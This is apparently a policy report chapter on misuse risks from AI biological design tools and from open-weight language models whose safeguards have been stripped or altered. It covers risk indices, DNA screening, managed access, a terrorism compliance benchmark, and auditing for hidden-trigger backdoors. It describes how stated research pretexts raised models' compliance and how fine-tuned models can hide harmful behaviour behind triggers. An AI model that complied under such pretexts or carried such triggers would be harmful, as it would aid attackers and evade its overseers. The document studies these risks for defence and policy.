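The Index doesn't name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in their *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Publishing the names would have shown malicious readers which tools to look for. But without the names, other scientists can't check the ratings, and the people who run a website hosting one of the 13 may not know it.

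The ratings are best treated as a way to decide which tools to examine first. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in more depth, including by trying to get dangerous results from them. These tests would need tight security because a successful attempt could produce a design too dangerous to publish.

### The Risk Index Observatory

An index like this goes out of date quickly. More than half of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

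RAND is therefore building a permanent version. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the observatory will track new tools and assess their capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. It will eventually search the web automatically, and a specialised language model will read the technical descriptions and suggest which tools experts should review. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with governments it trusts.

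The observatory will also include a "RIO calculator" for developers. They will enter a model's characteristics and release plan, and the calculator will estimate the risk and point to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate.

A self-assessment calculator could help in biology, where most developers mean well and may never have thought about misuse. A graduate student who learns that a planned release carries a high risk might decide to share the model with other laboratories on request instead of posting the weights. The calculator would be useless for the makers of nudification apps, who know what their products do and don't care. Even in biology, it depends on honest and accurate answers, and a developer is free to ignore the result.

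RAND has also developed a scoring tool that concentrates on viruses. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool for artificial intelligence enabled biological design*, the tool scores biological modifications on how severe their consequences could be and how much technical skill a person would need to make them. Better AI could reduce the skill needed without changing the severity. RAND proposes using the scores to set regulatory red lines and conditions for federal research funding. Funding conditions could reach many developers, since universities produce most of the published models.

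All these scores are only as reliable as the information used to produce them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the observatory relies on literature reviews and argues that basic measurements of biological models' abilities are still missing. A paper may exaggerate a tool's abilities or omit a dangerous ability that its authors never looked for.

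### How many models have safeguards

Bengio and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any form of safeguard. The original announcement, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* by Villalobos and Atanasov, gives slightly less precise figures, reporting safeguards in "fewer than 3%" of "360+" models. The safeguards Epoch AI counted included filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing some requests and restricting access.

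Epoch AI has since published a much larger survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2 percent had a documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, which are hardly biological tools. Excluding frontier language models, the share was 1.4 percent, or about 17 of more than 1,100 models, calculated from the report's percentages.

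The true number may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to read most of the papers, then checked by hand every safeguard the language model reported. This would have removed false positives, but it would not have found safeguards that the language model missed or that the developers never wrote about.

A low percentage also isn't alarming in itself, because many of these models probably don't need safeguards. Even among the advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, half required no immediate action. Knowing how many of the 13 Red tools had safeguards would be more useful. Outsiders can't work this out, because the Index doesn't name the tools and Epoch AI's public database omits the details of safeguards.

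Few developers seem to have looked for problems before release. Only 2.5 percent of the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models too. Skipping the assessment is harder to excuse than omitting safeguards, because a developer can't know a model is harmless without at least briefly considering how someone might misuse it.

Most of the models in the survey are small, typically with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, though one of the largest, the genome model Evo 2, has 40 billion. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the rescinded US threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological data would have covered only those at the top of the range. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes it as an open question whether compute is a good guide to these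 tools' capabilities. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute.

### Leaving hazardous data out

If data is the main constraint, developers could make a model safer by controlling its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, and the developers of the protein model ESM3 removed some viral and other pathogen data when training its open version. Unlike an output filter, this safeguard remains when someone copies the weights.

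Researchers have nevertheless found ways around several safeguards for biological tools, including data exclusion, so developers shouldn't rely on any one of them.

It is also unclear how much excluding pathogen data achieves. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, are closely tied to its training data. But all living things share ancestors, and viruses often have harmless relatives, so a model may learn a good deal about a dangerous organism without training on data from it. The LessWrong post identifies this as one of the main unknowns. If dangerous capabilities come mostly from pathogen data, withholding a small amount of data could reduce the risk with little effect on other research, but if a model can learn them from distant relatives, developers would have to withhold far more and might still fail.

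Even when excluding data on viruses that infect people works as a safeguard, it makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, because these are the viruses doctors most want to understand. One compromise would be to publish a version trained without the sensitive data and let approved scientists use one trained with it.

It is probably too late to restrict sequences that have been in public databases for years. Restricting new data is more realistic, especially laboratory measurements of how changes to a pathogen affect its behaviour. Such data is scarce and expensive to produce, and a laboratory can decide who gets it before sharing any of it.

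### Managed access

Under managed access, a developer keeps the model's weights private and runs the model on its own servers for approved users. Scientists apply for access, and the developer checks who they are, where they work and what they want to use the model for. The developer can keep records, limit requests and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously.

The American non-profit NTI has published a framework for controlling access to biological design models. Its *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* page describes the framework's risk levels, tiers of access and methods of checking that users are legitimate. A low-risk model could stay open to everyone, a riskier one might require an institutional account, and the most dangerous could be limited to a few named laboratories. Google DeepMind already lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach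 to a chosen target.

Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard, because monitoring, output screening and revocation all work only if the developer controls the model. The argument is strong, but it rests on how the system works rather than on measured results, since a developer can rarely show that a rejected applicant would have done harm.

Managed access is also uncommon. Only 3.8 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey were available solely through an interface the developer controlled. Only 23 percent had open weights, but 58 percent came with the code to run them and 46 percent with their training data, which would help someone rebuild a model whose weights were missing.

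The main obstacle to managed access is probably money. A drug company can afford servers and staff to check applications, but a university group may have only one graduate student to maintain the software until the grant runs out. Posting the weights costs almost nothing and lets other scientists verify the results. Managed access would be more practical if a funder or public institution hosted risky models for many laboratories.

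Such a service would have to be fair to scientists at little-known universities and in poorer countries, who might struggle to prove their legitimacy. It also couldn't stop every insider, because a scientist with a real job and a plausible project would pass the checks. Records of their requests could still help investigators later.

It would also be difficult to get everyone to take part. The tools in the Index came from 76 countries. GovAI contrasts this with the most advanced chatbots, which only a handful of companies produce, and expects self-regulation to work less well in biology. If one group publishes its model's weights, it can undermine the precautions of several others working on the same problem.

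### Screening DNA orders

A biological design is only text until someone makes the molecule. Scientists usually order custom DNA from a company, which can then check what they are buying. Many companies compare each order with a list of sequences of concern and may ask the customer to explain a match. Checking the customer is as important as comparing sequences, because a university with a licensed laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

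Screening has a big advantage over controls on models, because the supplier can check an order without knowing whether the design came from an open tool, a restricted one or a textbook. Bengio and colleagues say that synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so screening covers an important route.

AI makes it harder to screen sequences by resemblance, since a designed sequence can do the same job as a natural one while looking quite different. Microsoft researchers showed that existing screening software could miss such sequences, then reported the problem privately. Updated software detected many more of them. Chan and colleagues recommend assessing what a sequence is likely to do, as well as what it resembles. Predicting function is a harder scientific problem, and screening software will need regular updates as design tools improve.

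Customers may also worry about confidentiality, because a sequence can be a trade secret. This is not a good reason for a company to avoid screening, because the SecureDNA system can compare an order with a database of hazards without revealing the order to the database's owner or the hazards to the customer.

The largest gap is in the law, because existing American frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. A malicious customer can look for a company with weaker checks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, reports that an open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Legislators would also have to cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make their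 own DNA. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into these machines.

DNA screening would not have prevented anyone from making the 40,000 molecules from the drug-discovery experiment, because a chemist would make them from other chemicals. The equivalent controls for chemicals are rules on who can buy particular ingredients. Bengio and colleagues note that AI evaluations have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, so the safeguards for biology are not a complete system.

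In August 2026, another RAND report proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protecting biological tools and datasets, disrupting access to materials and preparing the health system for outbreaks (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The report treats preparation partly as deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain if doctors can contain an outbreak quickly. Preparation would also help against natural epidemics, so it is worth paying for even if the AI threat turns out to be small.

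### Whether laboratory skill is the bottleneck

Many scientists doubt that these tools add much danger. Computer design is only one step in making a weapon, and the remaining steps require equipment, controlled materials and practical skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) among the works arguing that these barriers remain significant for novices.

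In the most ambitious published result, researchers used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. However, expert biologists made and tested the viruses in a well-equipped laboratory, and the viruses can't infect people. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked.

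Experiments with general chatbots support the sceptics on practical work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access made slightly more progress on some steps. On computer-based work, however, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet across eight sets of biological tasks. NTI likewise distinguishes between modest help with laboratory work and substantial help with computational biology.

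These experiments don't settle the question, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025 and most of the evidence concerns beginners. Better designs might help trained biologists more, since they already have the practical skills. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, such trials also understate the risk because people exaggerate how much unwritten skill the work requires.

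Sceptics also argue that restrictions would hold back valuable science. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus would evolve and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. AlphaProteo's designs attached to their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. In another project, 97 percent of the AI-designed antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that can kill microbes, were active in experiments. A rule that delayed all biological tools would harm patients, some of whom might die waiting for a drug.

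This is a good reason to concentrate on the few riskiest tools, as the Index does, but a weaker argument against checking DNA orders, because the checks would rarely delay a legitimate scientist for long.

### AI agents that operate the tools

Until recently, the difficulty of using the tools was also an obstacle. Many run from a command line and require carefully prepared files, and the user has to know which tool suits the problem and how to interpret the results. Someone without training in both biology and programming might not have managed to install them.

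AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task and run other software, are removing this obstacle. A user can describe a goal in ordinary English, and the agent can choose a tool, prepare the input and explain the output. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment that found agents could already handle the initial steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. Junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with help from another system, CRISPR-GPT. They were researchers with access to a laboratory, so their success doesn't show that a complete beginner could do the same.

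AI agents could eventually reduce the need for practical skill as well. In one system, agents directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people did by hand. Few people own such a robot, but some commercial laboratories run experiments for remote customers. Those laboratories could also check customers' identities and designs, as DNA suppliers can.

It is still unclear how much agents add to the overall danger. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible agents make biological tools, or on whether novices or experts benefit more. But the argument that these tools are safe because they are hard to use is getting weaker, and a risk rating based on how hard a tool was to use in 2025 may already be too low.

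The Index assessed tools one at a time, so it could miss risks that appear only when an agent combines several. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together and doubts that safeguards built into individual tools will be enough. For risky work, it suggests that companies restrict which tools their agents can use, keep records and require human approval.

Companies can do this when the agent runs on their own servers, which gives them some influence over small biological models they didn't build. They lose that influence if a user connects the same tools to an open-weight language model at home, particularly one that someone has modified to stop it refusing requests.

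## Testing language models that someone else has altered

A company testing its own language model has the training records, staff who know the model well and the power to delay its release. Outsiders testing a model that a stranger has altered have none of these. They can usually download the weights and ask the model questions. This is enough to identify a model that openly answers harmful requests, but often not one that misbehaves only when its maker wants it to.

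### Finding the models

Standard evaluations depend on the developer's cooperation. Before the American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, it gave four outside organisations early access, and each looked for a different kind of problem. People who remove the safeguards from other companies' models don't send the altered versions to testers, so testers have to find them first.

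*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives an idea of how big that job is. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages and found 17,727 candidate repositories. A language model sorted these into 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies and a few hundred merged models and datasets, and rejected the remaining 30 percent as false matches. The researchers didn't check the model's sorting against human judgements, so the counts are approximate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from 17,104 candidates and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 uncensored models.

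About 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or gaming PC. People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, then about 338 a month after new software made them easier to produce.

A compressed copy of a model usually behaves much like the original, so testers wouldn't need to examine every copy if they knew which models were copies. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out which models on a site like Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons with current methods, which also can't handle models merged from several parents.

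As with image adapters, a keyword search also misses any model with a neutral name.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes it in CTC Sentinel as a deliberately modest pilot. The group listed 152 ways that people could misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. The models ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to their developers' flagships. Two were stripped models that third parties had made and posted on mainstream repositories, and the group tested these alongside the standard versions.

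Each test was one written question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The questions came in three versions, in which the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The group graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model, with three or four of each model's responses covering each type of misuse.

The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a test based only on refusal wording would have overstated their safety.

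Changing only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Hadley considers this a structural weakness in how developers build guardrails. Some difference is reasonable because researchers ask such questions, but a model can't verify that a user is a researcher.

Refusals also varied by subject. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Hadley infers that developers trained their models on the questions they expected.

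The two models with their guardrails removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, ranked least safe, along with two standard models from Mistral. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Open models with intact guardrails were therefore not consistently less safe than closed ones.

### Willingness and usefulness

The benchmark measures a model's disposition by whether it complies with requests, and measures uplift separately. As a baseline for uplift, the group had an AI agent search the web for each request and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The group then graded how much the model's answer added to that baseline. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, an assessment also has to cover whether the answer is accurate.

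About a third of all responses gave help beyond what a search would find. Since 43 percent were not full refusals, roughly a quarter of the responses that did not fully refuse apparently added little or nothing. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

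The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a weak stripped model answers all of 100 harmful requests, but only 5 answers are useful. A stronger model refuses 80 of them and gives 15 useful answers to the other 20. By compliance, the stripped model looks five times worse, but the stronger model gives three times as many useful answers.

High compliance is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the two stripped models are. Hadley's article reports their compliance but not their uplift or size. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the earlier study of modified open-weight models, also measured willingness, and found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests on average.

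*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards releases more dangerous capability in larger models than in smaller ones. This is somewhat reassuring about today's small models without safeguards, but less so about future ones, because small models keep improving.

The uplift measure depends on how well the agent searches, and a poor search would make every model look more helpful than it is. Hadley also argues that a model can do harm without revealing anything new, by encouraging someone over a long conversation until they are ready to act. This is plausible, but the pilot used only single questions, so it couldn't test the claim.

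### How much weight the pilot can bear

Hadley says every figure is a lower bound. The figures probably do understate what a persistent user could get, since rephrasing a refused request would sometimes produce an answer. But the overall percentages aren't necessarily lower bounds, because models might refuse more often on the 126 types of misuse that the group didn't test. Results could also differ in other languages, since the pilot was only in English.

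Two stripped models are too few to represent thousands. Hadley also runs the programme and argues in the same article that AI safety funders neglect these harms, so he has an interest in the results. The article doesn't explain who or what graded the responses, or how often graders agreed. None of this suggests the results are wrong, but an independent group should repeat the test.

GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, points out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 includes extremism among its tests of forbidden content, and that Anthropic used it as a scenario when testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hadley's claim that the willingness of AI models to help terrorists is "almost entirely unmeasured" is therefore a little too strong. But neither company's report defines extremism, so their results are hard to compare. These tests also cover the companies' own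 products, and nobody has a similar duty to test a model that someone else has altered.

Hadley considers whether terrorists will want such models, in response to Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin. They argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and adaptable tools. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this, but thinks a stripped model on a private computer is that kind of tool. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an assistant. Hadley doesn't say how many involved stripped models, or whether the attackers could have managed without AI.

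### An agent that audits fine-tuning

The benchmark works on models that comply openly. Other altered models behave normally unless the user includes a signal in the prompt that only their maker knows, so they can pass a standard set of questions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could detect harmful fine-tuning of this kind.

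They gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools to:

- read and summarise the fine-tuning data
- question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapting it to anything suspicious in the data
- write and run short programs

The agent chose which tools to use and in what order. It typically read some of the data, guessed what the fine-tuning was for and checked the guess by questioning the two models. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

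The researchers recreated eight published attacks, including hidden triggers and coded language, and made five harmless models for comparison. All 13 models were fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models. They ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 for each model with each combination of tools.

With every tool available, the agent flagged the model in 90 of its 160 audits of harmful models (56.2 percent), and it detected each of the eight attacks at least once. It raised one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Those 100 audits covered only five models, and even if they had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent.

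Some of the agent's suspicions about the harmless models were partly justified. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so an audit may find a real weakness in a model whose maker meant no harm.

Another version of the system ran ten audits and had a further agent review them. It detected 49.4 percent of the attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the two models. The test included too few harmless models to show that false alarms would stay at zero in wider use.

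### What a repository could do with it

Egler and colleagues designed the agent for companies that let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. Such a company has the training data and both the original and altered models. A model repository has the altered model and can often get the original, but may not have the data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 17,104 models but only 1,309 associated datasets, though several models can share a dataset.

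If an uploader did supply a dataset, the repository couldn't easily confirm that the model was trained on it. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, but Casper and colleagues say these require too much computation for large training runs.

The missing data matters a great deal. Suppose a repository receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are harmful. An auditor with all the tools flags 562 of the harmful ones and misses 438. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 innocent uploads, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are correct is:

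562 ÷ (562 + 9,990) = 5.3 percent

About one flag in 19 is therefore correct, even though the auditor wrongly flags only one innocent upload in 100. There are so many innocent uploads that this small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are harmful models. The table repeats the calculation for auditors with fewer tools, using the detection rates that Egler and colleagues measured at the same 1 percent false-positive rate.

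| What the auditor can use | Harmful uploads found, of 1,000 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 14 | 1 in 715 |
| A standard benchmark | 194 | 1 in 52 |
| The training data | 231 | 1 in 44 |
| All the tools | 562 | 1 in 19 |

A repository without training data would be limited to something like the first two rows. These figures are for disguised models. An ordinary stripped model answers harmful questions openly, so it should be much easier to find with a standard benchmark.

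Cost is a smaller obstacle than false alarms. A simple audit, which uses only the training data and questions to the models, takes several minutes and costs about $1, so a million audits would cost about $1 million. The full set of tools costs more. Spending an hour reviewing each of the 10,552 flags would take six people about a year.

The agent would be more useful for uploads that a repository already had reason to suspect, such as those from an account with earlier violations. If one in ten of these uploads were harmful, about 86 percent of the agent's flags would be correct. That accuracy might justify human review, but still not automatic deletion.

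A detector that needs only the weights would suit a repository better. For *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and trained a simple classifier to recognise adapters with hidden triggers. It classified every test adapter correctly, across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. As with the detectors for abuse adapters, real uploads would be a harder test. Because the classifier was trained to recognise hidden triggers, it might also miss an adapter that makes a model agree to every request.

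### Testing before release

Because altered models are so hard to find and test, Hadley wants any company releasing frontier weights to try removing its own model's guardrails before release and to publish the results. If the guardrails are easy to remove and the model is very capable, Hadley suggests that a controlled release, or no release, may be appropriate.

This kind of tamper test measures both how hard the safeguards are to remove and what the model can do without them. Hadley says no developer has published a test of how hard the safeguards are to remove for a major open-weight release. But OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss did test what the model could do without them, by fine-tuning it for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case.

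In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports that it fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The company assumed from the start that Inkling's refusals wouldn't last. It found that the altered versions remained comparable to other open-weight models, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

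Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a similar standard for a programming model, concluding that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present. Comparing a model with those already available makes sense because withholding it achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one for free. But every release raises the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

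Tamper tests are also hard to standardise. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and reports that defences added after a model's main training mostly failed. Casper and colleagues doubt that even much stronger defences would deter anyone, since overcoming them might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For now, it is probably more useful to measure what a model can do once its safeguards are gone.

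Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommend basing release decisions on that worst case. A developer would publish the weights if the risk was acceptable even for modified versions, restrict or stage the release if it wasn't, and suspend the release if the model crossed a red line. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, starting with vetted security partners and publishing the weights last. The company has an interest in a framework that lets it keep releasing models, but it has tried the approach. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed.

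These proposals concentrate on frontier models. Tse and colleagues want only lighter measures for models well below the frontier, such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Most of the small models that people strip of their safeguards would fall into this group. A company that already tests its largest model could still run a shorter version of those tests on the small models it releases alongside it.

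Even a thorough test shows only what the developer's own staff could get the model to do, and somebody with specialised data might get it to do more. A repository also can't learn from the test who has modified the model since it was tested.

### Duties on hosting firms

Hadley also wants legal or professional obligations to "follow the supply chain" after release. Model repositories, cloud companies and inference providers (which run models for customers over the internet) would all have some responsibility. Hadley proposes that inference providers check their customers. These checks could include asking what a customer's product does and acting on reports of misuse.

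The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and sells access to it. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used this model or the company's interface. They ranged from coding assistants to at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT. A duty to check on customers might require Venice.ai to cut off the clone, but wouldn't require it to withdraw the model.

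This approach suits large models best. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so almost everyone who uses it needs a hosting firm. People can use a stripped model with 8 billion parameters without one, so for small models the duty would have to fall mainly on repositories.

Repositories could start with the three accounts that made 52 percent of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data. Removing an original has much less effect, because the average original has 2.4 copies, often on other people's accounts or other sites. But stripped models were an incidental part of one of the three accounts' collection of more than 26,000 models, so deleting that account would mostly remove ordinary models.

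A repository would also need a rule about which stripped models to remove. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of 1,643 applications that used uncensored models as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model made these judgements too, but they suggest that banning every stripped model would affect many people with no clear harmful purpose. Restricting downloads of the most capable models, or checking the identity of people who want them, would be less drastic, though copies would still circulate.

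### The case for open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, sets out the industry's case against restricting open weights. Open weights let a small business or university adapt an advanced model without training one, let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and let outsiders look for flaws. The letter argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies eventually signed, including OpenAI. The benefits are real, even though many of the signers sell open models or the chips and services that people use to run them.

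Open weights also help with this testing. Tech Against Terrorism could examine two stripped models because anyone could download them, whereas investigators of criminal chatbots had to pay sellers who sometimes delivered nothing. Researchers can study how safeguards fail only if somebody gives them access to a model's weights.

The letter argues mainly against prohibition, which Hadley doesn't propose. He calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field, and Tech Against Terrorism says it isn't arguing for a ban. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation. The two sides are more likely to disagree about whether a bad test result should stop a release, since the letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a model's weights are open, people will already have copies by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm in the real world.

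## Official attention since the Bletchley Declaration

Hadley thinks AI policy has the wrong focus, and Puri similarly argues that governments have concentrated on models that need a lot of compute and left people exposed to smaller ones. Governments have known about harmful narrow AI since at least November 2023, when they mentioned it at their first AI safety summit. They have done more about it since then than critics sometimes suggest, particularly in Britain, but government testing still concentrates on frontier models.

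### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

At the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that particular risks arise from highly capable general-purpose models and from "specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", but the same sentence limits this to AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

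A specialised protein-design model might have met that condition in 2023, since it could do things no chatbot could. An adapter for making nude images of an actress almost certainly wouldn't have, because it adds only her likeness to a public model. The signatories therefore recognised that some specialised models could be dangerous, but they didn't promise to do anything about sexual deepfakes or fraud chatbots.

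The UK government had explained its interest in narrow AI shortly before the summit, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. Officials couldn't predict how general the riskiest systems would be, and they thought general systems might use narrow ones as tools. AI agents can now operate biological design software, which supports the second point.

The officials chose two kinds of risk for the summit: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They said they didn't want to minimise misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but left these to other international bodies and national policymakers, and neither list included sexual deepfakes.

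The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), the main discussion paper prepared for the same summit, left out narrow AI, so it covered neither image generators nor biological models. Its examples of powerful narrow systems were AlphaGo, which plays a board game; AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; and the image generator DALL·E 3.

This exclusion is better evidence of neglect than the declaration is, but the officials had a reasonable excuse. They were preparing a two-day meeting for about 100 people, and an agenda that covered every harmful use of AI would have achieved very little. The exclusion matters more if later programmes simply kept it.

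### From Seoul to the 2026 safety report

At the summit after Bletchley, held in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) counts 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. These plans can help with models that a company trains and controls, but they don't bind outsiders who remove the safeguards from a published model or train an adapter for it.

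The safety report also focuses on frontier AI. Its second edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. However, it defines general-purpose AI broadly enough to include much of what the British paper left out. Its examples include DALL·E 3, as well as AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 2, which it counts because scientists can adapt such models to a variety of tasks.

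The paper also discusses nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. But the paper found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are, partly because victims are often reluctant to report them.

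By 2026, at least the experts whom governments had asked for advice knew about the problem. The report doesn't recommend policies, so governments had to decide for themselves what to do.

### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The institute studies six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

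The institute chooses what to study by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse. The last consideration favours frontier models almost by definition. DeepNude was making fake nudes on home computers in 2019, so that harm doesn't require a more advanced model.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a team for crime. When the government announced the institute's new name, it said the team would work with the Home Office and listed AI-made child abuse images as one of the team's subjects. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the institute also advertised for more staff for this work.

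One of its tests resembles Hadley's terrorism benchmark. Working with other parts of government, researchers wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a larger set, put them to a variety of models and had a language model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Both groups used single written questions with no follow-up, but these researchers, unlike Hadley's group, measured only compliance, so their test couldn't show how much an answer would help a criminal.

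Governments do sometimes ask whether models will help criminals, so Hadley is wrong if the complaint is that they never do. But the institute aims its criminal misuse tests at frontier AI, and it says it can't publish all its methods because the work is sensitive. The research agenda mentions child abuse material from open-source models only as an "emerging area".

The AI Security Institute has since worked with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to write a protocol on AI-generated child sexual abuse material for companies that develop or host AI models. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes measures such as monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. It acknowledges that testing base models before release can't prevent later misuse, especially when offenders run open-weight models on their own computers. The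 institute is also mapping how offenders make and exchange this material, and it helped shape the British law that will let authorised testers check whether models can generate it.

The institute's work on small, altered models and the companies that distribute them is the best evidence against the charge of neglect. Its main weakness is that the protocol is voluntary. Responsible repositories may adopt it, but the institute can only encourage the others to do so.

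### The American centre

The United States had its own AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs CAISI, listed its focus areas:

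- spreading AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Work on secure deployment might cover some kinds of misuse, but nothing on this list is specifically about sexual deepfakes, fraud or child abuse material.

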